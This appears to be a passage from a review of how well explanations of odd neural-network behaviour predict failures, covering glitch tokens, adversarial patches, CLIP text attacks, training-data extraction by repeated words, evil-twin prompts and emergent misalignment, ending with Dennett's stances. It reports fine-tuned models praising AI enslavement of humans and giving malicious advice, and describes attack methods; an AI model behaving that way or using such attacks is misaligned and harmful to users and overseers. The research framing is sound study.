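Researchers can use a ranking of under-trained tokens to identify which tokens a model will probably fail to repeat, but not to predict what it will output instead. Those outputs first drew attention to glitch tokens, and predicting them is a harder test of the explanation.

### What GPT-3 gave in place of the token

Rumbelow and Watkins got most of the strange outputs from davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They asked it to repeat each token, using 12 wordings of the request and a temperature of zero. Some replies were evasions, such as "You are not authorized to access this information", and others were insults. Some were stable substitutions. When asked to repeat " Dragonbound", the model always answered "Deity", and when asked to repeat "龍喚士", it could answer " Dragonbound". With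 many tokens, the same prompt produced different answers on different runs.

Under-training explains well why models fail to repeat glitch tokens. GPT2-small, GPT2-xl and GPT-J each failed on about half or more of the anomalous tokens, yet they copied 89, 94 and 100, respectively, of 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. These strings were presumably as new to the models as any username, but the tokenizer could build them from familiar tokens. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't stop a model from repeating a string.

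Under-training is less useful for sorting the failures into types. Rumbelow and Watkins called a token "merely confused" rather than "truly weird" if ChatGPT or davinci-instruct-beta could reproduce it without much trouble in some settings. They admit that this distinction is imprecise, and under-training doesn't make it more precise. For example, they class "oreAndOnline" as weird but its equally obscure fragment "oreAnd" as confused.

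A reader of their post asked another GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, to list words associated with each token. For "gmaxwell", the username of someone involved with Bitcoin, it listed "Cryptocurrency, Blockchain, Bitcoin". For " SolidGoldMagikarp", it listed "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate" and other synonyms of "distribute". For "attRot", a variable in the game Kerbal Space Program, it gave answers about gods and mythology. The answer for "gmaxwell" is right, so training must have taught the model something about that token. The model gives " SolidGoldMagikarp" the same wrong meaning across different prompts. All three tokens were rare, so rarity alone could not have predicted these differences.

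Some of the strangest content came from the prompts. In one experiment from the same discussion, the model had to interpret a list of glitch tokens as a coded language describing its speaker. It produced a speech by a "powerful being", and it still produced one by "a sentient being" when someone left out the list and kept the rest of the prompt.

The most common oddity is also the hardest to explain. Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15% of their many thousands of completions contained " newcom", a token that GPT-3 could repeat normally. "slaught", "senal" and " volunte" also kept appearing, though less often. All four look like leftovers of byte-pair encoding, from "newcomer", "slaughter", "arsenal" and "volunteer". Such fragments rarely come next in real text, so training should mostly have lowered their scores.

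Under-training could still explain " newcom" after the fact. The output embeddings of unused tokens drift away from the model's usual final vectors, so an unusual final vector could favor them. In the earlier two-number example, the unused tokens ended at (−0.8, 0.1) and (−0.9, −0.2). They score −2.3 and −2.9 with an ordinary final vector of (3, 1), but 2.4 and 2.7 with an abnormal one of (−3, 0). This explanation is speculative, and it would favor rare tokens in general, not " newcom" in particular. GPT-2 and GPT-J share GPT-3's vocabulary and fail on many of the same tokens, but Rumbelow and Watkins found no sign of " newcom" in either model's outputs. They guessed that the token has a "privileged position" among GPT-3's embeddings, which OpenAI had not released.

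### Fingerprints from a base model

The odd outputs were more useful for tracing where a model came from. OpenAI made its "Instruct" models by training base models, which only continue text, to follow instructions. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* starts from a guess about why " SolidGoldMagikarp" leads to "distribute" or "disperse". If training hardly changes a token's embedding, the embedding stays near its random starting value, which may be close to the embedding of some real concept. Two models should then give similar odd responses if they had the same random starting values, but not otherwise.

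For each Instruct model, the test took a token that the model strongly favored when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and measured the probability that five base models gave that token after the same prompt.

| Instruct model | Favored token | Highest base model | Second-highest base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re" (24.43%) | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" (65.17%) | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% |
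| text-curie-001 | "Go" (11.91%) | curie, 2.79% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis" (99.99%) | code-davinci-002, 32.04% | davinci, 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | "dist" (99.84%) | code-davinci-002, 32.74% | ada, 0.06% |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc" (67.23%) | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | "e" (22.75%) | babbage, 0.072% | davinci, 0.057% |

The first three matches agree with the models' names, and code-davinci-002 was already known to be the base of the next two models. The curie and code-davinci-002 matches are very strong, with the right base model ahead by a factor of several hundred. The ada match is weak, since 0.30% against 0.20% on a single prompt could easily be chance. The prompt's ending also varied between comparisons, which gave the experimenter some room to find a match. The post names no base model for the last two models.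 They may have come from a base model outside the five, or further training may have erased the fingerprint.

The prediction is detailed because it concerns the output itself, but it is based on another model's odd output, not on how much training the token received. It also doesn't fully determine the output. The base model code-davinci-002 was almost evenly split between "dis" and "dist", the beginnings of "disperse" and "distribute". One of its Instruct versions produced "disperse" and the other produced "distribute".

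That near-tie may explain why answers can vary at temperature zero, since tiny rounding differences between runs could change which of two almost equal scores is higher. An under-trained embedding might well cause such ties. But text-davinci-002 gave "dis" a probability of 99.99% in response to the same glitch token, so we can't say that under-training predicts variation either.

The matches don't confirm the guess about random starting values. An Instruct model inherits all of its base model's weights, so it would probably inherit the odd responses whatever had caused them. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) found that models trained on exactly the same data can still be told apart. Something besides the data must therefore make them distinguishable, but this finding doesn't explain " SolidGoldMagikarp". A direct test would be to train two models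 separately from the same random starting values and compare their responses to glitch tokens.

### The contexts of " practition"

If a token appeared a few times in a model's training data, the contexts might indicate what the model learned about it. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024) lists the 13 occurrences of " practition" in OpenWebText. Six are forms of a supposed verb, as in "practitioning monarchs" and "practitioned by ESPN". Five are misspellings such as "practitioneer", and two are the ordinary word split by a hyphen or a space.

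The study then found that another GPT-2 fragment, "ortunately", with a count of 14, also behaved like a glitch token, but " volunte", with a count of 34, did not. Only these few tokens support a threshold between 14 and 34, and it would not carry over to other models. "ertodd" has a count of 125 and is still among the anomalous tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins collected with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, whose training text was different. *Glitch Token Catalog* extends the count to the rest of GPT-2's vocabulary and reports that most of the rare tokens tested behave as glitch tokens.

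In a few cases, a token's output does resemble its source. GPT-2 continues "assetsadobe" with the web address of a nature.org photograph nearly every time. The tokenizer added "natureconservancy" at almost the same point in building its vocabulary, which supports the idea that both tokens came from copies of that website. But the study inferred the source from the output, so the match is post hoc.

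Another proposed link between a token's source and the model's output involves usernames from the counting forum r/counting. A reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's first post found that ChatGPT sometimes treated these names as numbers, and suggested that the model had mostly seen them surrounded by numbers. If so, we might expect GPT-2 to count when given one of the names. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports trying to make it count, without success. When given " SolidGoldMagikarp" or " TheNitromeFan" followed by a blank line, GPT-2 instead produced text that reads like forum posts, but the study doesn't compare this with its output for ordinary names in the same format.

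A fairer test would use the list of contexts for " practition" to predict that GPT-2 will tend to continue the token with "ing", "ed" or "eer", and then measure the probabilities. The study links the token's rarity to its failure, but it doesn't report what GPT-2 outputs after " practition", so it doesn't show whether the contexts predict the output. This test wouldn't work for a token that never occurred in training, because it would have no contexts.

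### Building the same string from other tokens

Splitting a glitch token's string into different tokens can test whether the token is at fault, but only if models can read text split in unusual ways. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 benchmarks by randomly splitting the normal tokens into smaller ones, which produced sequences the models had never seen in training.

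| Instruction-tuned model | Performance kept with random splits | Performance kept with one token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Base models did much worse. They often picked up the meaning of a prompt but wrote replies full of errors like "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues traced the tolerance to instruction tuning, and found evidence that base models treat the split text as misspelled and imitate the mistakes. The repair test therefore makes little sense for a base model such as GPT-2. Even in an instruction-tuned model, a failed repair doesn't rule out the original token as the cause, because the unusual split may have caused a separate failure.

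For each glitch token, *GlitchPatch* searches for a replacement sequence of normal tokens that decodes to the same bytes. It ranks the candidates by how often the model fails on their parts, singly and in neighboring pairs, then tests up to eight of them on the model. A replacement must also pass four prompts that weren't used to choose it, and the final evaluation uses another set of prompts. The model's weights and the rest of the input stay the same.

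Across ten models, this fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens on average, with a range of 80.50% to 91.04%. That figure includes failures at spelling and length, and splitting a word can help a model work with its letters even when the word's token is fine. Zheng and colleagues raised Llama-3.1's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5% just by giving it one token per character. The rate for only the tokens that the models had failed to repeat is a better causal test, and it is nearly as high, at 82.24%.

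Splitting tokens by a fixed rule worked much less well.

| Replacement | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the token's last merge | 38.38% | 41.86% | 43.53% |
| One token per character or byte, with no length limit | 47.58% | 51.29% | 53.89% |
| Sequence found by search | 85.00% | 87.50% | 89.00% |

The fixed splits did worse than they should have if a bad token were the whole problem. They often leave the model with other parts that it handles badly, and they can also harm well-trained words. When *GlitchPatch* removed the merges behind all of a model's glitch tokens, the normal word "Infrastructure" also split into three tokens, and Qwen3.8 then failed on it.

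The search fixed 71.83% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens even when it tested only one candidate for each, the one with the most reliable parts. Its success therefore doesn't come only from having many tries, and is good evidence that many failures depend on the tokens rather than the string. The remaining failures include the 5% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens that have no alternative sequence. Repair was less complete in more realistic tasks. On samples of 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models, it raised accuracy at copying text exactly from 39.5% to 65.7%.

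The results provide less evidence about under-training. Llama 3.1 8B failed to repeat 11,733 tokens in this evaluation, about 9% of its vocabulary, whereas Land and Bartolo typically found severe under-training in 1% or less. If under-training were the cause, a good split should help most where the embeddings show the clearest signs of it, but *GlitchPatch* doesn't compare repair rates for under-trained and well-trained tokens.

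The same evaluation includes GlitchEdit, a repair by Tang and colleagues that mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of normal neighbors. It fixed 58.39% of glitch tokens. Because GlitchEdit changes only the embedding, its successes are more direct evidence of a fault there than the successes of a repair that changes the tokens. They don't show how the embedding went wrong.

### Correcting the model's internal activity

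In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) left the token in place and adjusted the model's internal activity as it processed the token. They compared this activity for normal and glitch tokens in Llama 2 and found the largest differences in layers 19 to 31 of 32. Their repair uses two groups of neurons, here meaning individual numbers inside a layer. One group is active for more than 99% of a sample of normal tokens, and the other is inactive for all of them. When the model reads a glitch token, the method adds a constant to the first group and divides the second by another constant. In Llama 2, it does this only in layers 19 to 28, because changes very close to the output made the repair less effective.

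Across five models, this repaired 50.06% of the tokens that the models had failed to repeat, ranging from 37.60% for Mistral to 62.58% for Llama 2. Adjusting the same neurons by amounts fixed in advance repaired 36.79%. The abnormal activity therefore seems to contribute to the failure. But the comparison doesn't show that these particular neurons matter, because both versions adjust the same ones.

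The successes suggest that a model sometimes contains the information needed to output a glitch token's string but for some reason doesn't use it. The two constants are the same for every glitch token in a model, so they can't specify which string to output, and that information must already have been in the model. This explanation fits tokens with a little training better than tokens whose input embeddings have shrunk almost to zero.

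The repair rate may be lower in other tests. *GlitchPatch* ran the method on its own set of ten models and reports an average of 24.63%, or about 23% when only repetition counts. The correction also lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 45.3% to 41.7%.

The most direct test of under-training would be to train the model further on its glitch tokens. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar by training Llama 2 further on 3,000 questions and answers about repeating strings. The model's MMLU score fell to 22.9%, and its success rate on a set of programming problems fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. They don't report what share of glitch tokens this training fixed, so it is unclear whether the model learned to repeat them.

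## Have explanations by represented content or by character predicted failures?

Some explanations of model failures, unlike those based on gradients or token counts, depend on what a network represents. One might be that a neuron responds to baseballs as well as sharks' mouths, or that a model has come to behave like a malicious assistant. Such explanations are easy to invent after a failure.

### Pictures composed by hand

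In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped what each layer of GoogLeNet represents. GoogLeNet is the classifier that mistook the panda for a gibbon. They ran a million ImageNet pictures through it and recorded how strongly each neuron in a layer responded at one random spot in each picture. They arranged these records on a plane with similar ones close together, divided the plane into cells and averaged the records in each cell. For each cell, they used optimization to generate a picture that would produce its average, and they estimated which labels the cell supports.

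One cell that supported "great white shark" looked like white teeth in a pink mouth, but it supported "baseball" even more strongly, apparently because of the red stitching. The researchers therefore pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed GoogLeNet's label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". A shiny round shape that supported "steam locomotive" also supported "scuba diver", probably because it resembles an air tank.

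This does well on the rivals test, because explanations based on linearity or noise give no reason to expect a whale with a baseball to be labeled a shark. It also gets the top grade for detail, because it specifies both the input and the resulting label. Carter and colleagues tested sets of ten sample patches on 1,000 pictures of the relevant class, and about two in five pictures changed to the intended label. The rate rose to about one in two when they chose the best corner and size for each patch, but that choice uses the results, so two in five is the fairer figure. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that it wasn't just covering up evidence for the right label.

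They tested only one network, on pictures from its own training set, and they say that many comparisons between labels suggest no such patch. Patches made by optimization also work much more reliably. But unlike most explanations of strange behavior, the maps revealed these weaknesses "before we knew to look for them".

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) described neurons with logical formulas. It scored each formula by dividing the area where the neuron is active and the formula is true by the area where either holds. If a neuron is active on 100 pixels, a formula covers 80 and they share 60, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. In a scene classifier, each neuron's best formula scored an average of 0.059 with one concept and 0.099 with up to ten, so even the longer formulas left most of the neurons' activity unexplained.

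Some of these explanations still led to successful predictions. The formula for one neuron that supported "swimming hole" was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". When Mu and Andreas turned the water in a picture blue, the label changed to "grotto", both in the network they had studied and in several others trained on the same collection. Another neuron supported "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the label to "clean room" in the network they had studied but not in all of the others. These are selected examples, and Mu and Andreas give no overall success rate.

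They also studied a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron responded to "nobody" in the second sentence and made the model more likely to answer "contradiction". In one pair, the first sentence said that three women were preparing a meal and the second was "The ladies are cooking." Mu and Andreas changed the second to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the first neither implies nor contradicts, and the model answered "contradiction". But other researchers had already found that "nobody" was among the words most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data. Anyone with those word counts could have made the same prediction without looking at a neuron, so this example does badly on the rivals test.

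### Written labels on pictures

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. Some of its neurons respond to a photograph of a thing, a drawing of it and its written name. One responds to spiders, to the word "spider" and to Spider-Man. According to the paper's list of contributions, Alec Radford proposed attacking the model with written words after the team discovered that it used text to classify pictures, and Chelsea Voss then confirmed that the attacks worked.

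To measure how well they worked, the team wrote a short text in the same eight places on each of 1,000 pictures. An attack counted as a success only if the target label came first and had not come first before. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives these rates:

| Text | Target label | How the team found the text | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | Reading neurons | 95.4% |
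| shark | great white shark | Searching all label names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Reading neurons | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | Reading neurons | 36.4% |

The general prediction that written words can mislead CLIP did very well. It is less clear how much the individual neurons added. "Shark" came from a search for names that worked, so its success rate doesn't test a forecast. Once people knew that CLIP could read, they could easily have guessed that "trash" would suggest a waste container.

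The "$$$" attack is therefore the best evidence that reading neurons can predict failures, although it has the lowest success rate. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, reports that a "finance neuron" responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and that adding the string made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. Few people would have thought of that text without seeing what the neuron responds to.

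### A repeated word that resembles the start of a text

Language models asked to repeat an ordinary word, such as "poem", many times may drift into unrelated text. Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that this could make ChatGPT reveal text from its training data. They also noticed that the model's internal vectors for the repeated word became similar to its vector for the start of a text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues explained why in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025).

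Their explanation concerns attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different positions in a text. At each position, the model takes a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones. Many models give a very large weight to the first token, which is known as an attention sink. In Llama 2, the sink forms in three steps:

1. Parts of the first attention layer, called heads, mostly give weight to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so its average contains only itself, and this marks it as the first.
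2. A few neurons respond to the mark and add very large values to the token's vector.
3. Later layers give this large vector a lot of weight.

A long run of one word produces nearly the same average as that word on its own. If ten other tokens come first, the word then appears n times, and every token gets equal weight, the first ten make up 10/(10 + n) of the average, which is half when n is 10 but only about 1% when n is 1,000. The rest consists of identical copies, so the average approaches the vector for one copy. Yona and colleagues proved that this also happens with unequal weights as the number of repetitions grows. The model then treats the repeated words as if each were the first.

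The explanation for the repeated-word failure is post hoc, but the team also tested it by intervention. Switching off the neurons in the second step greatly reduced the abnormally large vectors in four models. A related edit stopped the failure in the team's examples and changed scores on five benchmarks by −1.83 to +0.97 points across three models.

The explanation also led to a new kind of input that an explanation based on repetition alone would not have suggested. Different heads in Llama 2 identify the first token for different groups of words, so Yona and colleagues reasoned that two words from the same group might both receive the mark without any repetition. They tried "Sch Com" and "elements description". The vectors for the second words had lengths of 16.5 and 14.3, far above those of ordinary tokens. (The first words also had very long vectors, but the first token of any text does.)

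This prediction passes the date and rivals tests and specifies the input, but Yona and colleagues measured only the step before the failure. Long vectors show that the words received the mark, but they did not measure how often such phrases make a model produce unrelated text, because they found leaks of training data hard to assess.

Repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" doesn't create a sink in Llama 2, and the explanation doesn't account for these exceptions. It also doesn't predict how many repetitions are needed, which ranged from 450 in Llama 1 to 4,000 in Llama 3. The first-layer behavior was specific to Llama 2, so the method for constructing new phrases may not work on other models.

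### Prompts written by a search

A computer search can also produce prompts that look like nonsense but work like ordinary requests. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) found such replacements for many ordinary prompts and reported that they transfer between models. In one case, several models were more likely to explain how stars form after "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" than after a plain question.

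Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, looked for regularities in these prompts. In each of up to 50 rounds, their search used gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tried a sample of them and kept the best. It produced 208 ten-token prompts that made the language model Pythia-6.9B generate a chosen continuation exactly. The researchers then deleted, replaced and shuffled the tokens.

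About a fifth of the tokens in the prompts could be removed without changing the continuation, but the last token almost never could. It often led naturally into the continuation, as when an opening quotation mark came before a sentence from a film review. The last token and the first word of the continuation appeared together in the model's training text about as often as pairs in normal prose, whereas most pairs inside the prompts never appeared there. Some of the other tokens could be replaced with many unrelated ones, while others had only a few working substitutes, which tended to have similar meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

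These results were post hoc, but they led to a conjecture that the team wrote down before testing. They expected that moving the last token would ruin the continuation and that the order of the others would matter much less. They measured overlap with the original continuation on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling every token reduced the overlap to 0.03, and shuffling all but the last reduced it to 0.06. The last token therefore mattered, but the conjecture was wrong about the others. The team then suggested that neighboring tokens form short units. They supported this by finding that when two neighbors occurred together in the training text, the prompt's order was the more common one 60.5% of the time. However, the team devised this explanation after seeing the results, and 60.5% is only modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

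The team repeated the experiments with new prompts for five other models.

| Model | Prompts | Could be shortened | Overlap, all shuffled | Overlap, last token kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73.2% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

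The last token remained important in all of the models, but the number of useless tokens fell to an average of 0.4 out of ten in OLMo-7B-Instruct. The last token was also the hardest to delete from ordinary English prompts, which are a better test because they did not come from the same search.

Rakotonirina and colleagues could also judge fairly well which tokens mattered. Tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. In a sample of 50 tokens, all four judges agreed on 63.3%, where coin tosses would give 12.5%. But the judges could see the continuation, so they were explaining a known output instead of predicting one. They also only analyzed existing prompts. A harder test would be to write a new nonsense prompt by hand, using a suitable last token and a few keywords, and see whether it produces the intended text.

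### A change of character that experts didn't foresee

For *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's main chat model at the time. They trained it a little further on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. When asked unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave malicious advice. About 20% of its answers to selected questions were misaligned in this way.

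The researchers surveyed experts before publication, and the survey showed that the result was highly unexpected, according to Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who studied the effect later in 2025. The idea of a model with a character was already familiar, but it had not led the experts to expect this. An explanation based on character can make the result seem obvious in hindsight, because a person who secretly plants security holes is probably unpleasant in other ways too.

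The later explanation often refers to a persona. On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker by learning to continue text from many sources, and fine-tuning on bad behavior makes it more likely to imitate a bad one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified the feature inside a model that most strongly made its answers misaligned when artificially increased. The researchers then looked at what activated the feature. In the training text, quotations from morally questionable characters activated it most, and among prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training, those that assigned the model a new character did. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. The researchers tested the feature's effect by intervening on the model, but they interpreted it as a persona only after seeing what activated it.

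### Predictions of the persona account

One way to make the persona account more precise is to treat fine-tuning as evidence about who is speaking:

odds of a malicious speaker after n examples = odds before × rⁿ

Here r is how many times more likely a malicious speaker is to produce each example than a helpful speaker is. If the odds that the speaker is malicious start at 1 to 1,000 and r is 2, ten examples bring them to about even, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Nobody has shown that models carry out this calculation, but it makes the account's implications easier to see.

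If the examples include a request for insecure code, a helpful assistant would also write it, so r is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. Reframing bad behavior as requested should therefore limit its spread. Betley and colleagues had already run a control experiment in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. The basic prediction follows from the account without any adjustment, but it fails the date test because the result came first.

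*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (October 2025) tested a more specific version. It added requests for bad behavior to the training prompts, such as a request for code that works only on the provided test case, and left them out after training. The paper hypothesizes that the more strongly a request produces the bad behavior before training, the better it prevents the model from learning that behavior. This prediction is useful because researchers can rank the requests before fine-tuning. The paper reports that stronger requests did protect better, and it included requests unrelated to the behavior as a control.

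The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), shows how limited the protection is. Its models were trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and behaved normally without that instruction. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" did so to some degree.

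The return of bad behavior after "You are evil" fits the persona account, because training had linked the behavior to that description. The effect of "You write secure code" is harder to explain by character, since that prompt describes a responsible assistant. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to misbehave in contexts that resemble its training, including those about writing code. This explanation also covers why the method works at all. If the prompt already makes the bad answer likely, training has less to change in the model's behavior without it. The same reasoning would apply to training on code that passes only one test, which has no obvious connection with a malicious character.

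Researchers also use "persona vectors" to predict which training data will change a model's traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes these vectors as directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. An automatic procedure finds each direction from a plain-language description of the trait. To screen training data, researchers measure how far the activity for each example differs from the base model's along that direction. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activity differs by (1, 1), the score is 0.6 + 0.8, or 1.4. Examples with high scores are likely to shift the trait.

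According to the textbook, picking out individual examples before training catches problems that content filters based on language models miss. This is a more demanding prediction than the general claim that bad data produce a bad character, because it applies to specific examples. It gives less support to the idea of a persona, since a direction labelled "evil" could predict how training changes the model even if it tracked something simpler, such as a hostile tone.

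### One character or many kinds of damage?

If different kinds of bad data lead to the same character, the resulting models should come to prefer the same bad answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its training topic eight times, and between 26.8% and 34.5% of the answers were misaligned. The study also measured how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of the bad answer relative to the good one in pairs of answers. The bad answers came from the medical model, but the average shift on ten pairs kept for validation was about as large in the financial (0.296) and sports (0.290) models as in the medical model (0.290).

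This agreement is evidence against the idea that each dataset damages the model in its own way. It doesn't show that the shared change is a character, because all three datasets could have made the model more willing to give harmful advice.

A more serious rival explanation is that fine-tuning on any unusual data can disturb a model's good behavior. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment relies too much on human-like descriptions, tested this with two datasets that contain nothing malicious, one expressing aesthetic preferences and the other scatological ones. The fine-tuned models each gave 1,200 answers to eight questions from Betley's team, and a language model judged whether the answers were coherent and aligned.

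| Training data | Misaligned answers | Counted among |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26.8% | 1,344 answers |
| Financial | 34.5% | 1,344 answers |
| Sports | 27.3% | 1,344 answers |
| Aesthetic preferences | 5.88% | 918 coherent answers |
| Scatological preferences | 4.52% | 1,039 coherent answers |

The rates for harmless data are much lower, as one would expect from the persona account. But the two studies used different questions and methods, so the data may not explain the whole gap. *Position* also cites a rate of 4.01% from other researchers who trained a model on deliberately misaligned code, and that rate is no higher than its own results for harmless data.

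The persona account does not easily explain these results, because an unusual taste in art is poor evidence of a malicious speaker. Odd preferences may suggest an odd or rebellious character who might also hold harmful views, but someone who chooses the character after seeing the results can find one to fit almost any dataset. To test the account fairly, researchers would have to say beforehand which harmless datasets suggest a bad character.

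Neither account, as stated, predicts which questions will bring out the misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. The prediction used only the activity produced by the question itself, so it doesn't depend on describing the model's character.

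## What does the record imply for choosing a physical, design or intentional stance?

Researchers have explained odd model behavior by gradients, by token counts and by the character a model seems to have taken on. These explanations describe the model at different levels, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way of choosing between such levels. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move.

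### Three ways to predict a chess computer

From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's moves using its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but the player would have to trace electrical signals from the key press to the printed reply. From the design stance, the player follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the player ascribes a goal (winning) and some information (the position on the board) to the machine, then works out the best move. ("Intentional" here refers to beliefs and desires in general, not to doing something on purpose.) Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so a human opponent's only real hope was to work out what the best move would be.

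A design-stance prediction fails if something breaks. An intentional prediction also fails if the program isn't good enough to find the best move. In both cases, the predictor has to move down a level. If a creature follows a rule of logic on some subjects but not others, one can add a separate rule for each subject to the description. With enough of these rules, it becomes easier to drop the assumption of rationality and ask how the creature is built. When something breaks, the predictor has to turn to physics. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), later a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), gives the example of an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium, where knowing when the alarm is set to ring doesn't help predict what the clock will do.

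Dennett justifies a stance by what it adds to prediction. If we say that a lectern believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew it wouldn't, and Dennett objects that we "tailored the beliefs and desires to fit", which makes this explanation a pure case of accommodation. He adds that people are free to adopt any stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact.

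### Where each explanation belongs

| Explanation | Nearest stance | Why the fit is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Design | The attack also needs the network's actual weights |
| Distance from errors under noise | None clearly | It predicts behavior from other behavior and some geometry |
| Tokenizer mismatch | Design | It concerns how developers made the model, not what any part is for |
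| Short input embedding | Physical | The number means little without a theory of training |
| Activation atlas | Between design and intentional | It ascribes content but no beliefs or goals |
| Persona | Intentional | Researchers also measure personas as directions in internal activity |

Almost none of these explanations is physical in Dennett's strict sense, because an embedding is a list of numbers that would be the same on a different chip. The closest to a physical explanation is the suggestion that GPT-3's answers vary at temperature zero because of rounding differences between runs. For networks, the physical stance is more useful if it covers the weights and activity, described without reference to their purpose.

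The linearity hypothesis makes a design-stance prediction, even though it predicts that the classifier will fail at its purpose. It starts from engineers' decision to use nearly linear units because they are easy to train. Predicting failure from this decision is consistent with the design stance if we separate levels of design, as Dennett does. When GoogLeNet labeled the panda a gibbon, every unit computed its sum correctly, but the classifier as a whole gave the wrong answer. Someone who knows how the units work can predict this design weakness without assuming that any of them malfunctioned.

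The mismatch account is harder to place among Dennett's stances because it concerns how a model is made. Someone who knows that developers borrowed a tokenizer can expect glitch tokens without inspecting the model, just as a mechanic who knows that a factory ran out of a certain gear can predict which clocks will stop without opening one or looking at the blueprint. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) separates the study of how training forms a network's mechanisms from mechanistic interpretability, which has mostly described the mechanisms that trained networks have. The mismatch account belongs to the study of training. Dennett has no separate stance for it, and the design stance is the nearest.

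Anyone with the weights can measure an embedding's length, so the measurement is physical. But deciding to measure it and interpreting the result depend on knowing the training procedure, as the two versions of OLMo showed.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) draws a distinction that is useful for explanations by represented content. Conceptual interpretability identifies the concepts a system uses, while propositional interpretability identifies what it believes, wants or supposes. The concepts "kill" and "humans" might both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". The atlas of GoogLeNet is conceptual. Its makers could predict that adding a baseball to an image of a whale would make the network classify it as a shark, without ascribing any belief to the network.

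Dennett would still say that they had taken out a "loan of intelligence", because anyone who calls an internal event a signal or a message assumes that something in the system can read it. The theorist then has to explain the reading by finding a mechanism that does it. The atlas partly explained it by estimating how much each pattern of activity supports each label. The persona account explains less, since nobody has shown how a model would work out which speaker it should imitate.

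### The case for moving down a level

The explanations used to find new glitch tokens involve no beliefs or goals. Land and Bartolo found candidates by looking for leftover pieces in a vocabulary and by ranking embeddings. For adversarial images, the gradient gave the exact change to make to every pixel. Dennett's account would roughly predict this, since treating the system as a competent agent gives the wrong answer in these cases.

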